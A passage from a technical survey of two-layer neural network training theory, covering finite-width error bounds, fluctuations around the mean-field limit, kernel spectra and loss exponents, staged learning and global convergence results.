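The difference matters when reusing the hidden layer for another task. Yang and Hu computed word embeddings, the hidden layer's responses to single words, for infinitely wide networks. Under NTK scaling the embeddings were essentially random, while in the feature-learning limit they separated the names of cities from those of states. St-Arnaud and colleagues reply that this test used a linear network with one hidden layer and gave every word an input orthogonal to all the others, which makes the initial responses to different words independent. With ReLUs and a second hidden layer, the initial responses are correlated, which gives the features some structure even though they stay fixed. St-Arnaud and colleagues agree that under NTK scaling the features of networks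 with one hidden layer stay random and constant.

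## Choosing the width and step size

The output scale determines which limit a network approaches as it widens, but the random draw of its initial neurons and the size and noise of its training steps determine how close it is to that limit at a given width.

Propagation of chaos addresses the error from drawing the initial neurons at random. The neurons start independent, but each one then moves according to the residual, which depends on all of them. If they stay nearly independent, their average output stays close to that of the infinitely wide network.

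### Pairing each neuron with a copy

The standard proof gives every neuron $\theta_i$ a copy $\bar\theta_i$ that starts with the same parameters. The real neuron moves with velocity $v(\theta_i;\hat\rho_t)$, where $\hat\rho_t$ is the distribution of the $N$ real neurons. The copy moves with velocity $v(\bar\theta_i;\rho_t)$, where $\rho_t$ is the distribution of neurons in the infinitely wide network. The copies do not influence one another, so at time $t$ they are still independent samples from $\rho_t$, and their average output differs from the limit by order $1/\sqrt N$. The rest of the proof bounds the gap $\Delta_i=\theta_i-\bar\theta_i$ between each neuron and its copy.

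With $\bar\rho_t$ for the distribution of the copies, the gap starts at zero and changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\Delta_i}{dt}=\big[v(\theta_i;\hat\rho_t)-v(\bar\theta_i;\hat\rho_t)\big]+\big[v(\bar\theta_i;\hat\rho_t)-v(\bar\theta_i;\bar\rho_t)\big]+\big[v(\bar\theta_i;\bar\rho_t)-v(\bar\theta_i;\rho_t)\big].$$

The first bracket compares two positions in the same field, and the second compares the fields of the real neurons and the copies. If the velocity is smooth, each is at most a constant $\ell$ times the largest gap $\delta$. The third bracket is sampling error, of order $C/\sqrt N$ up to a logarithm. Hence

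$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}\le 2\ell\,\delta+\frac{C}{\sqrt N},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta(t)\le\frac{C}{2\ell\sqrt N}\big(e^{2\ell t}-1\big).$$

This last step uses Grönwall's inequality. The exponential comes from assuming that every gap always grows at the fastest possible rate.

### The 2019 bound

In 2019 Mei and colleagues applied this argument in four stages, comparing the limit with the copies, the copies with gradient flow on $N$ neurons, gradient flow with gradient descent, and gradient descent with stochastic gradient descent. Write $\eta$ for the step size in the update $\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\eta\,r\,\nabla_\theta h$, so that $k$ steps take a time $t=k\eta$. For a network that divides its output by $N$, this corresponds to a learning rate of $\eta N$ in ordinary software. Let $D$ be the number of parameters per neuron. If the output weights are fixed, then up to time $T\ge1$ the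 loss of the real network differs from that of the limit by at most

$$K e^{KT}\left[\frac{\sqrt{\log N}+z}{\sqrt N}+\big(\sqrt{D+\log N}+z\big)\sqrt\eta\right]$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$. The constant $K$ depends on the activation and the data distribution. The theorem requires a bounded activation, which excludes the ReLU.

The first term does not depend on the dimension, so the required width does not grow with the dimension as long as $K$ and $T$ stay fixed. The 2018 analysis required $N$ to be much larger than $D$. For the two Gaussian clouds with different spreads, the new bound reduces the sufficient width from order $d$ to a constant, while the number of examples is still of order $d$.

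The second term requires $\eta$ to be well below $1/D$. The gradient from a single example has length about $\sqrt D$, and much of it is noise. Over $T/\eta$ steps the noise adds up like a random walk, to a distance of about $\eta\sqrt D\cdot\sqrt{T/\eta}=\sqrt{\eta DT}$. For $D=100$ and $T=1$, this is 0.32 if $\eta=0.001$ and 0.1 if $\eta=0.0001$. Averaging each step over $B$ examples divides the variance of the noise by $B$, but adding neurons does not reduce it, because the same example moves all of them at once.

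The kernel gives a similar threshold. One step on an example $x$ multiplies the residual at $x$ by about $1-\eta H_\rho(x,x)$. For ReLU neurons with standard Gaussian weights, $H_\rho(x,x)=|x|^2$, which is about $D$ if the input coordinates are of order one. When $\eta$ exceeds $2/D$, each step therefore increases the error on the example it uses.

The factor $e^{KT}$ makes the bound useless for long training. Suppose $K=1$, and ignore the logarithm. With 10,000 neurons, the first term reaches 1 at $T=4.6$. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 at $T=10$ would require about $5\times10^{12}$ neurons. If the output weights are also trained, $T^3$ replaces $T$ in the exponent, and the same guarantee at $T=3$ requires about $3\times10^{27}$ neurons.

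Many high-dimensional problems need a training time that grows with $d$. If the time is of order $\log d$, the required width is still polynomial in $d$, because $e^{2K\log d}=d^{2K}$. If the time grows like a power of $d$, the required width is exponential in that power.

### Adding noise or strong weight decay

Errors accumulate more slowly if the dynamics also damp them. Noisy training, which adds a diffusion term, does this if the distributions it passes through satisfy a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with a common constant. Diffusion then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the stationary distribution at a fixed relative rate. Sampling keeps introducing new error, but earlier error decays, so the total does not build up and the bound holds for all times.

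The drawback is a longer running time. An accurate fit needs weak noise, with a $\beta$ that grows with $d$. If the potential $\Psi$ varies by $B$ over the parameter space, the convergence rate that the standard estimate guarantees contains a factor $e^{-\beta B}$. With $\beta=500$ and $B=0.1$, that factor is about $2\times10^{-22}$. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) points out that the exponential dependence has moved from the width to the number of steps.

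Strong weight decay can replace the noise. Guillin, Nectoux and Stos (2026) prove bounds that hold for all times in *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities*, if the weight decay $\lambda$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the size and smoothness of the neurons and the size of the labels. Each update then brings any two sets of parameters closer together. If the bounds on these sizes and on the smoothness all equal 1, the threshold is 3. The penalty for neurons with $|\theta|=1$ is then at least 1.5, while a network that outputs zero has a loss of at most 0.5.

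Under this condition, each update also brings any two neurons in the same network closer together, because it uses the same example and residual for both. Eventually all the neurons reach the same point, and the network computes the function of a single neuron. The theorem is therefore of little use for networks that have to learn several features.

### Long searches before the loss falls

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, reach training times that grow like a power of $d$ without noise. Their main example has Gaussian inputs and a target $\sigma(w_*\cdot x)$ with a single hidden direction $w_*$. The expansion of $\sigma$ in Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian inputs, starts at degree $k\ge4$. The neurons lie on the unit sphere and have no trainable output weights. Early in training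 they barely feel the target, and their overlap $c=w\cdot w_*$ grows roughly as

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=c^{k-1}.$$

A small error in $c$ grows at the relative rate $(k-1)c^{k-2}$, which is $k-1$ times the relative growth rate of $c$. So while the overlap rises from $c_0$ to $c_t$, the error grows by a factor of only $(c_t/c_0)^{k-1}$. Errors therefore grow very little while a neuron stays near its starting point, even if it stays there for a long time.

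For $k=4$ and $d=32$, a typical overlap starts at $1/\sqrt{32}\approx0.18$. In the simplified equation, it takes 15.5 units of time to reach 1, and an error grows by a factor of 181 over that time. Grönwall's inequality with the largest growth rate, 3, would only bound this factor by about $10^{20}$.

Real neurons also affect one another, so an error in one could spread to another that is about to grow. To rule this out, the theorem assumes that neurons are on average insensitive to each other until they come close to the target directions. It also assumes that the target consists of finitely many symmetrically arranged neurons, each of which attracts the neurons near it.

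The proof requires $d^{13k}$ neurons and $d^{11k}$ examples. The width is polynomial in $d$, but for $k=4$ and $d=32$ it is about $10^{78}$ neurons. In their simulations with $d=32$, the squared difference between the outputs of a narrow and a much wider network fell at least as fast as $1/N$, starting at the smallest width they tried, $N=4{,}096$. This also held for targets that violate the assumptions, such as the product of four $\pm1$ inputs. They looked for a target of this kind for which the limit fails but did not find one. They did not test extensively how the gap grows with $d$.

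The infinite-width approximation can fail for networks without the constraint on the sphere. If $\sigma$ scales with its argument, as the ReLU does, neurons that start well aligned with $w_*$ can grow exponentially and dominate the output. For $k=4$ and $d=10{,}000$, a typical overlap is 0.01. An infinitely wide network contains some neurons with overlap 0.1 and can learn by amplifying them in a time of order $\sqrt d=100$. Only about one neuron in $10^{23}$ starts with such an overlap, so a network of any practical width must learn through its ordinary neurons, which takes a time of order $d=10{,}000$. Training unbounded output weights can have the same effect.

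### Using the decay of the loss

Glasgow and Bruna's 2026 theorem covers training for an unlimited time. To see how it avoids the exponential, expand the velocity to first order in the gaps:

$$\frac{d\Delta_i}{dt}\approx\mathbb E\big[r\,\nabla^2_\theta h(x;\bar\theta_i)\big]\Delta_i-\frac1N\sum_j\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta h(x;\bar\theta_i)\,\nabla_\theta h(x;\bar\theta_j)^{\mathsf T}\big]\Delta_j+\text{sampling error}.$$

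The second term never increases the mean squared gap. It describes how the network corrects the change in output that the gaps cause. Only the first term can amplify errors, and it contains the residual, so its strength is at most a constant $C$ times $\sqrt{L_t}$, where $L_t$ is the excess loss of the infinitely wide network. Errors therefore grow by at most a factor of

$$\exp\Big(C\int_0^t\sqrt{L_s}\,ds\Big)$$

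instead of $e^{Ct}$. If the loss falls like $(1+t)^{-3}$, the integral never exceeds 2. If it falls like $(1+t)^{-2}$, the integral grows like $\log(1+t)$, and the factor is a power of the training time.

The sampling error still pushes the neurons at every moment, so the gaps between them and their copies can grow in proportion to $t$. Some of this growth has little effect on the output. The second term has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the tangent kernel $H_\rho$, and along a direction with a small eigenvalue $\mu$ the gap settles at about $1/\sqrt{\mu N}$. For $\mu=10^{-4}$ and $N=10{,}000$ the gap is about 1, so the neurons end up far from their copies. The resulting change in the output is only $\sqrt\mu$ times as large, or 0.01. Glasgow and Bruna therefore bound the difference between the outputs, which they call weak propagation of chaos, rather than the distance between the neurons.

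Suppose that the excess loss of the limit falls at least as fast as $t^{-p}$ with $p>2$. Then with high probability, at all times and up to logarithms,

$$\mathbb E_x\big[(f_N(x)-f(x))^2\big]\le C'\Big(\frac dN\Big)^{\min(p,6)/6}.$$

The constant $C'$ depends exponentially on the integral of $\sqrt{L_t}$. For $p=3$, halving the squared gap takes four times as many neurons, and for $p\ge6$ it takes twice as many. The proof controls the neurons directly only until a time of order $N^{1/6}$, which is about 5 for 10,000 neurons. By then both networks are close to the target, and the finite network's loss cannot rise under gradient flow, so the two networks stay close to each other.

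The theorem extends to finite datasets and finite steps, with a bound that shrinks polynomially in the number of examples and in $1/\eta$. If the initial search before the loss starts to fall takes time of order $\log d$, the required width grows only polynomially in $d$. If the search time grows as a power of $d$, the constant becomes exponential again, so the theorem does not replace the 2025 result. The theorem also requires a smooth activation. The authors expect it to hold for trained output weights but have not checked every detail.

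Whether the loss falls fast enough depends on the target. Experiments on a ReLU network with 32,768 neurons, with both layers trained up to time 512, tracked the running integral of $\sqrt{L_t}$ for four targets. With two-dimensional inputs, the integral kept growing for the least smooth target and levelled off for the other three. With 128-dimensional inputs, it levelled off for all four. In a separate test on a sphere, the loss went to zero for a target concentrated on a singular set, but too slowly for the theorem to apply. It is not known whether the limit fails when the loss falls more slowly than $t^{-2}$.

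### Fluctuations around the limit

The bounds limit how far a network can stray, whereas central limit theorems describe the typical deviation. To leading order, the output of a finite network is the limit plus an average over its initial neurons:

$$f_N(x)\approx f(x)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N G_t\big(x;\theta_i(0)\big).$$

Here $G_t$ has mean zero and measures how much a neuron that started at $\theta_i(0)$ changes the output at time $t$. At the start, $G_0$ is one neuron's contribution minus its mean. Since the initial neurons are independent, the deviation is approximately Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)/\sqrt N$. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos later proved a theorem of this kind for training over a fixed time.

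The order in which width and training time go to infinity matters. According to Glasgow and Bruna, a 2020 central limit theorem by Chen, Rotskoff and others takes the width to infinity first, which removes the higher-order errors that a network of fixed width has when it trains for a long time. Glasgow and Bruna's own bound accounts for these errors, but it reaches the $1/N$ rate only if the loss decays faster, as $t^{-6}$ instead of $t^{-4}$.

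Fluctuation results can also provide error bars. Guillin and colleagues show that the output at a given input deviates from its mean over training runs by more than $r$ with probability at most $2e^{-Nr^2/2s}$, where $s$ stays bounded as the width and training time grow. With 95 percent probability, the deviation is then below $2.7\sqrt{s/N}$. This again assumes their strong weight decay. They also bound the distance between the whole neuron distributions. In $D$ dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from typically shrinks only like $N^{-1/D}$, so they compare one-dimensional projections, which gives rates that don't depend on the dimension.

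Under NTK scaling, the fluctuations do not shrink as the width grows, because the infinite-width limit is a random function. The output of the untrained ReLU network from the previous section has a standard deviation of 0.71 at every width, whereas mean-field scaling divides this by $\sqrt N$. Disagreement between two NTK networks with different seeds therefore does not indicate how close they are to the infinite-width limit.

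### Training at widths N, 2N and 4N

None of the theorems has constants sharp enough to choose a width, so in practice one trains at several widths and compares the results. The procedure below follows the 2025 simulations, in which the smaller network starts with a subset of the larger network's neurons.

1. Fix the step $\eta$ and use a learning rate of $\eta N$ at width $N$, so that equal numbers of steps correspond to equal times.
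2. For each seed, draw $4N$ neurons. Train one network on the first $N$ of them, one on the first $2N$ and one on all $4N$, with the same examples in the same order. Use a new draw of neurons and a new order for each seed.
3. At several times, record the outputs on a fixed set of test inputs. Compute the spread, which is the standard deviation across seeds, and the gap, which is the root-mean-square difference between two widths with the same seed.
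4. Plot both against the width on logarithmic axes, and repeat with $\eta/2$ and twice as many steps.

The formula for the fluctuations predicts a spread of $\sigma_t/\sqrt N$ at width $N$ and a gap of $\sigma_t\sqrt{1/N-1/M}$ between widths $N$ and $M>N$. The table uses $N=1{,}000$ and $\sigma_t^2=0.5$, the value for the untrained ReLU network above. The second row adds a random error of 0.02 from the choice of examples, which is the same at every width.

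| Case | Spread at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 neurons | Gap from 1,000 to 2,000 and from 2,000 to 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field limit, small steps | 0.022, 0.016, 0.011 | 0.016, 0.011 |
| Mean-field limit, steps too large | 0.030, 0.025, 0.023 | 0.016, 0.011 |
| NTK scaling | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.54, 0.54 |

In the first row, each doubling multiplies both quantities by 0.71. If the spread levels off while the gap keeps falling, the step is too large, and halving $\eta$ should multiply the level where the spread settles by about 0.71. The noise from the examples cancels in the gap because it affects all three networks almost equally. With 20 seeds, the estimated spread at one input is off by about 16 percent, so small differences between the ratios mean little.

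Having too few neurons changes the average loss as well as the spread across seeds. The loss curve averaged over seeds shifts from one width to the next, or some seeds reach a low loss while others stay on a plateau. If doubling the width further brings the ratio of the gaps to 0.71, the network was too narrow.

The limit can fail because the gap grows exponentially, like $e^{\kappa t}/\sqrt N$. The curves for two widths then agree at first and separate later. Each doubling of the width delays the separation by $0.35/\kappa$, so even a thousandfold increase delays it by only $3.5/\kappa$. Another warning sign is a loss that starts to fall earlier at every doubling without settling, which suggests that rare, well-aligned neurons are driving the training. For long runs, it also helps to plot the running integral of the square root of the excess loss at the largest width. If this integral levels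 off, the loss is decaying fast enough for the 2026 theorem's main condition.

Gaps between individual neurons do not by themselves indicate a problem. In simulations by Glasgow and colleagues, the distance between paired neurons grew steadily with time, while the difference between the outputs shrank during almost all of training.

The three widths can agree with each other and still differ from the infinite-width limit. In the example with one useful neuron in $10^{23}$, networks of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 neurons would all learn at about the same slow pace, while the limit would learn the target a hundred times sooner.

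## Predicting the course of training

If the kernel stays fixed, the whole loss curve can be calculated from the kernel, the inputs and the target. In the mean-field regime the kernel changes, so this calculation describes only the end of training. Earlier, the loss curve can have long plateaus and sudden drops that no fixed kernel produces.

### Each eigenfunction decays at its own rate

An eigenfunction $e_n$ of the kernel is a function that the kernel average only rescales:

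$$\mathbb E_{x'}\big[H(x,x')\,e_n(x')\big]=\lambda_n\,e_n(x).$$

Order the eigenvalues $\lambda_n$ from largest to smallest, scale the eigenfunctions so that $\mathbb E[e_n^2]=1$, and write the initial residual as $r_0=\sum_n c_n e_n$. For a fixed kernel, the residual equation then separates into one equation per eigenfunction, with the solution

$$r_t=\sum_n c_n\,e^{-\lambda_n t}\,e_n,\qquad L(t)=\frac12\sum_n c_n^2\,e^{-2\lambda_n t}.$$

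The kernel and the input distribution set the rates $\lambda_n$. The target enters only through the coefficients $c_n$.

With a finite training set and an invertible kernel matrix, the smallest eigenvalue is positive and the loss eventually falls exponentially. A smooth distribution of inputs has infinitely many eigenvalues that approach zero, so some part of the error is always slow. Suppose that the eigenvalues follow a power law, $\lambda_n\approx\Lambda n^{-p}$, and that the target does too, with $\sum_{m\ge n}c_m^2\approx Kn^{-q}$. By time $t$, training has mostly removed the components with $2\lambda_nt>1$, which are those with $n<(2\Lambda t)^{1/p}$. The others have hardly changed, so the remaining loss is about

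$$L(t)\approx\frac K2\,(2\Lambda t)^{-q/p}.$$

Velikanov and Yarotsky proved that the exact asymptotic formula has an additional factor, $\Gamma(q/p+1)$, which accounts for the components near the threshold. This factor lies between 0.88 and 1 whenever $q/p\le1$.

On a finite dataset, the power law lasts until $t$ is about the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue, after which the decay is exponential. For 10,000 examples and $p=5/4$, that eigenvalue is roughly $10^{-5}\Lambda$, so the exponential phase starts around $t=10^5/\Lambda$.

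### The kink in the ReLU kernel

Where would power-law eigenvalues come from? For ReLU networks they come from the kernel's behaviour near equal inputs. Expanding its two angular functions for small $\varphi$ gives

$$\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi=\pi-\frac\pi2\varphi^2+\frac13\varphi^3+\dots,\qquad(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi=\pi-\varphi-\frac\pi2\varphi^2+\dots$$

In a network with biases, $\varphi$ is proportional to the distance between two nearby inputs. Odd powers of a distance are not smooth at zero, although even powers are. In one dimension, for example, $|x-x'|$ has a corner at $x'=x$, while $(x-x')^2$ is smooth there. The first non-smooth term therefore has degree 3 in $H_{\text{out}}$ and degree 1 in $H_{\text{in}}$, so the full kernel has a kink of degree 1 that comes entirely from training the input weights.

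The kink determines the small eigenvalues because rapidly oscillating waves are approximately eigenfunctions. In one dimension, the integral of $-|x-x'|\cos(kx')$ over $x'$ is $2\cos(kx)/k^2$, so a wave of frequency $k$ has an eigenvalue proportional to $1/k^2$. In $d$ dimensions, a singularity of degree $s$ gives eigenvalues proportional to $k^{-(d+s)}$. A bounded region holds on the order of $k^d$ independent waves of frequency below $k$, so the $n$-th wave has a frequency proportional to $n^{1/d}$ and

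$$\lambda_n\propto n^{-(1+s/d)}.$$

For the ReLU kernel, $s=1$ and the eigenvalues fall like $n^{-(1+1/d)}$. Velikanov and Yarotsky take this rule from a 1970 theorem of Birman and Solomjak on singular kernels. The rule holds for any smooth input density that falls off quickly, symmetric or not, and the density affects only the constant $\Lambda$.

### Loss exponents for two kinds of target

When $s=1$, by time $t$ training has removed the components of the error with frequencies up to about $t^{1/(d+1)}$. The remaining loss comes from the part of the target above that frequency.

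The first target is an indicator function, equal to 1 inside a region and 0 outside, as in classification. The jump at the boundary produces waves of amplitude $1/k$ at frequency $k$ in the direction across the boundary, and the squared amplitudes above frequency $k$ add up to about $1/k$. The loss therefore falls like $t^{-1/(d+1)}$. The remaining error lies in a band around the boundary, and the band's width shrinks at the same rate.

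The second target is the output of another very wide ReLU network with random weights, which is a draw from a Gaussian process with covariance $H_{\text{out}}$. That covariance has a singularity of degree 3, so the squared amplitudes at frequency $k$ fall like $k^{-(d+3)}$. There are about $k^{d-1}$ waves at frequency $k$, so the squared amplitudes above $k$ sum to order $k^{-3}$. The loss falls like $t^{-3/(d+1)}$.

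These exponents shrink quickly as the dimension grows. In four dimensions, reducing the loss tenfold takes about 46 times as long for the random-network target and 100,000 times as long for the indicator. In ten dimensions, the factors are about 4,600 and $10^{11}$.

Velikanov and Yarotsky confirmed the power laws in two and four dimensions, using inputs from a mixture of eight Gaussians with random centres to remove any symmetry. They computed eigenvalues from 10,000 points and trained networks of 3,000 neurons. The eigenvalues settle into their power law later in higher dimensions, so a practical training run there may end before the asymptotic exponent appears.

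Networks with smoother activations learn rough targets more slowly. For the error function, which has no kink, the eigenvalues in one experiment fell roughly exponentially in $n$. If that fit holds for all $n$, the loss on a target with power-law coefficients decreases only like a power of $\log t$.

### The same exponents in the mean-field regime

If a mean-field network approaches a distribution $\rho_\infty$ that fits the target exactly, its neurons hardly move near the end of training, so the residual again follows a linear equation, with the kernel $H_{\rho_\infty}$ instead of the initial kernel.

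This kernel has the same kind of kink. Its input-weight part adds up $a^2$ over the neurons active on both inputs. Moving $x'$ a short distance away from $x$ switches off the neurons whose boundaries lie between them, and their number is proportional to the distance, whichever way $x'$ moves. Writing the bias separately and $\rho_2(w,b)=\int a^2\rho_\infty(a,w,b)\,da$, Velikanov and Yarotsky find the singular part

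$$H_{\text{sing}}(x,x')=-\frac{\sqrt{1+|x|^2}}2\int_{w\cdot x+b=0}\big|w\cdot(x-x')\big|\,\rho_2(dw,db).$$

The integral runs over the neurons whose boundary passes through $x$, weighted by the second moment of the output weight. Since the kink again has degree 1, the eigenvalues decay as $n^{-(1+1/d)}$ and the loss has the same exponents as in the lazy regime.

The constants differ because training changes where the boundaries lie and how large $a^2$ is there. If training made the kink ten times stronger everywhere, the network would reach any loss level late in training in a tenth of the time. At a fixed late time, with exponent 3/5, the loss would be about a quarter as large.

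The test used a random-network target in four dimensions, for which the predicted exponents are 3/5 for the loss and 5/4 for the eigenvalues. The kernel changed significantly during training, so computing its spectrum at several times tested the prediction on several different mean-field kernels. The paper plots the measured loss and spectra beside the predicted power laws but gives no fitted exponents. The test is also mild, because a random-network target has no small set of relevant directions for the neurons to find.

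The result assumes that $\rho_\infty$ has a smooth density. If the neurons have condensed onto a few directions, $\rho_\infty$ has no such density, and the kernel matrix has limited rank instead of a power-law spectrum. The result also assumes an exact fit, which excludes targets with a jump, such as the indicator function, because a mean-field ReLU network whose weights have finite second moments computes a continuous function.

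### The step function's kernel

Velikanov and Yarotsky do not cover the step function. The exponents below are a derivation from their argument and not results that they state.

With ordinary gradients, the kernel $(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi$ is linear in $\varphi$, so it has a kink of degree 1 and its eigenvalues fall like $n^{-(1+1/d)}$, as for a fully trained ReLU network. This kernel does not change during training under either scaling, so the loss exponents are also the same in both regimes. If the target is a random step network, its covariance also has degree 1, and the loss falls like $t^{-1/(d+1)}$, the same rate as for an indicator target.

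With the delta-function derivative, the $1/\varphi$ growth near equal inputs gives $s=-1$. For $d\ge2$ and dense training data, a wave of frequency $k$ has an eigenvalue proportional to $k^{-(d-1)}$, and high frequencies decay faster.

| Kernel | First singular term | Eigenvalues | Loss, indicator target | Loss, random ReLU target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, both layers trained | $\varphi$ | $n^{-(1+1/d)}$ | $t^{-1/(d+1)}$ | $t^{-3/(d+1)}$ |
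| ReLU, output weights only | $\varphi^3$ | $n^{-(1+3/d)}$ | $t^{-1/(d+3)}$ | $t^{-3/(d+3)}$ |
| Step, ordinary gradient | $\varphi$ | $n^{-(1+1/d)}$ | $t^{-1/(d+1)}$ | $t^{-3/(d+1)}$ |
| Step, delta derivative | $1/\varphi$ | $n^{-(1-1/d)}$ | $t^{-1/(d-1)}$ | $t^{-3/(d-1)}$ |

### Plateaus followed by drops

With a fixed kernel, the training loss under gradient flow is a sum of decaying exponentials with positive coefficients. Its second derivative is therefore positive, so the loss falls fastest at the start and flattens from then on. If the loss stays level and then falls more steeply, the kernel must have changed.

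A single linear neuron $f(x)=a\,w\,x$ shows how a changing kernel can speed up training. Let the target be $x$, the input have variance 1, and both weights start at 0.001. The product $m=aw$ satisfies $dm/dt=2m(1-m)$, because the kernel's strength is $a^2+w^2=2m$. The loss takes 5.4 units of time to fall to 90 percent of its initial value and only 1.8 more to fall to 10 percent. The kernel grows a millionfold during training. If it stayed at its initial value, halving the error would take about 350,000 units of time.

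The learning curve of a fixed kernel method can also have steps when plotted against the logarithm of time. Rotationally symmetric inputs give groups of equal eigenvalues, and Velikanov and Yarotsky's spectra for such data look like staircases. When the input dimension $d$ is high, the groups are far apart. As Berthier and colleagues recount, a kernel method then learns the degree-$l$ polynomial part of the target after a time of order $d^l$. Each step takes much longer than the last, and the order of the steps depends on the kernel and the inputs, not on the target.

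### Learning a target in stages

Berthier and colleagues describe a different mechanism that works in a time that does not grow with $d$. Their inputs are standard Gaussian, and the target $g_*(u_*\cdot x)$ depends on the input only through one hidden direction. They expand the target function and the activation in normalised Hermite polynomials, with coefficients $g_k$ and $\sigma_k$. The input weights stay on the unit sphere, and the output weights learn $1/\varepsilon$ times as fast as the input weights.

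In the limit of infinite width and dimension, every neuron has only two variables, $a$ and its overlap $c=w\cdot u_*$ with the hidden direction, and all overlaps start at zero. The equations are

$$\dot a=\frac1\varepsilon\sum_{k\ge0}\sigma_k c^k R_k,\qquad \dot c=a(1-c^2)\sum_{k\ge1}k\,\sigma_k c^{k-1}R_k,\qquad R_k=g_k-\sigma_k\,\mathbb E_\rho[a\,c^k].$$

$R_k$ is the part of degree $k$ that the network has not yet learned. With $c=0$, only $R_0$ acts on $a$. In a time of order $\varepsilon$, it moves the average output weight to the value that fits the target's constant part.

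The linear part comes next. While $c$ is small, $\dot a\approx\sigma_1g_1c/\varepsilon$ and $\dot c\approx\sigma_1g_1a$, so the two feed each other and both grow like $e^{\sigma_1g_1t/\sqrt\varepsilon}$. This growth concerns each neuron's deviation from the average output weight: neurons above the average turn towards $u_*$ and those below it turn away. The product $ac$ starts at order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and reaches order one at about

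$$t=\frac{1}{4\sigma_1g_1}\sqrt\varepsilon\,\log\frac1\varepsilon.$$

Until then the loss is nearly flat. By then $a$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ and $c$ is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, and substituting these into the quadratic terms gives a time of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for the next stage. For general degree $l\ge2$, the predicted time is a constant times $\varepsilon^{1/2l}$. The table sets all constants and coefficients to 1.

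| Part of the target | Predicted time | For $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ | Fixed kernel, $d=100$ (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $\varepsilon$ | $10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| Linear | $\frac14\sqrt\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 0.0035 | 100 |
| Quadratic | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| Cubic | $\varepsilon^{1/6}$ | 0.1 | 1,000,000 |

After each stage, the loss is half the sum of the squared coefficients not yet learned. The last two columns use different units of time, so only their growth down the table can be compared.

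The order fails for some targets and activations. If some $\sigma_k$ is zero, the network never learns the part of degree $k$. The ReLU is the sum of $z/2$ and $|z|/2$, so its odd coefficients beyond the first are zero, and a ReLU network without biases never learns a cubic part. The order also fails if the target has neither a constant nor a linear part. Berthier and colleagues prove the scenario in special cases and otherwise rely on non-rigorous expansions and simulations.

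Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved the predictions for the first two stages, including the constant $1/(4\sigma_1g_1)$, for bounded initial output weights and positive Hermite coefficients. They also corrected the original argument for the quadratic stage, which left out the parts already learned. As the neurons move towards the quadratic part, they disturb the fit of the constant and linear parts, and the forces that restore this fit are as strong as those driving the new learning.

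In simulations with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, the simplified equations predicted that the quadratic part would grow significantly earlier than it did. An approximation that holds the learned parts exactly fixed came much closer. In this approximation, a small fraction of neurons also grew very large while the rest rearranged to compensate. The analysis of this stage keeps only the first three Hermite parts and does not establish when the quadratic part is fully learned.

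### Changes that the loss does not show

During a plateau, the kernel may be changing in ways that determine how training proceeds. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) solve one case in full in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*. The network is linear, with two weight matrices and many outputs, and it trains on inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The second layer starts at zero, and the first starts at a random matrix whose singular values all equal $\sqrt{2c}$ for a small $c$. The width is a fixed fraction of the input dimension, so this is not the mean-field limit.

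Within a time of order one, the directions to which the network responds turn towards those of the target. The output remains near zero and the loss does not change. The network learns the target's singular values much later, largest first: one of size $S$ appears in the output at about

$$t=\frac{\log(1/c)}{2S}.$$

For $c=10^{-8}$, the singular values 2, 1 and 0.5 appear at times 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4. In finite dimension, the loss falls in separate drops, one for each singular value. When the dimension and the number of singular values grow together, the drops merge into a continuous decrease.

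The initial kernel instead predicts that every component of the error in the first layer's initial subspace shrinks at the same rate, $2c$, which takes around $5\times10^7$ units of time, and that the error outside that subspace never changes. Martin and colleagues simulated networks with 500 inputs and 375 neurons, and both the alignment and the loss curves approached the limits their theory predicts as $c$ shrank. The theory covers only the fit to the training data, not performance on new inputs.

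### When the flow reaches a global minimum

None of these results shows that a general mean-field network reaches the lowest possible loss. The theorem of Chizat and Bach comes closest, but it relies on four main assumptions.

1. The loss is a convex, smooth function of the network's output.
2. A neuron's contribution is homogeneous of degree 2, so scaling all its parameters by $c>0$ multiplies the contribution by $c^2$, and its gradient is locally Lipschitz.
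3. The initial neurons lie in a bounded region and separate a small sphere around the origin from a larger one: every continuous path between the spheres meets the support of $\rho_0$.
4. The neuron distribution converges in Wasserstein distance as $t\to\infty$.

The limit is then a global minimum. For a finite network, the loss approaches the same value as width and time grow, regardless of which grows faster. The result also requires a technical regularity condition, which Chizat and Bach consider unimportant in practice. A second version, for bounded activations such as the sigmoid, needs homogeneity only in $a$. Its third condition holds, for example, if all output weights start at zero and the initial input weights and biases fill the whole space.

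The proof uses homogeneity to show how training escapes bad stationary points. If a stationary distribution is not optimal, the potential $\Psi$ is negative in some direction. Since $\Psi$ scales with the square of a neuron's size, any neuron pointing that way is pushed outward and grows exponentially. The third assumption guarantees that such neurons exist, and it continues to hold during training because a continuous flow cannot open a gap in the set of neurons. With two parameters, for example, the neurons can form a closed loop around the origin, which the flow can bend but not break. A finite set of points cannot form such a loop, so the theorem needs infinite width.

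The standard ReLU network satisfies the second assumption only formally, because its gradient is discontinuous. Chizat and Bach instead prove the ReLU case for a network with fixed random output signs, whose input weights are signed squares of the trained parameters. In an experiment with standard ReLU networks on a two-dimensional problem whose target was a network with 4 neurons, training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and 100.

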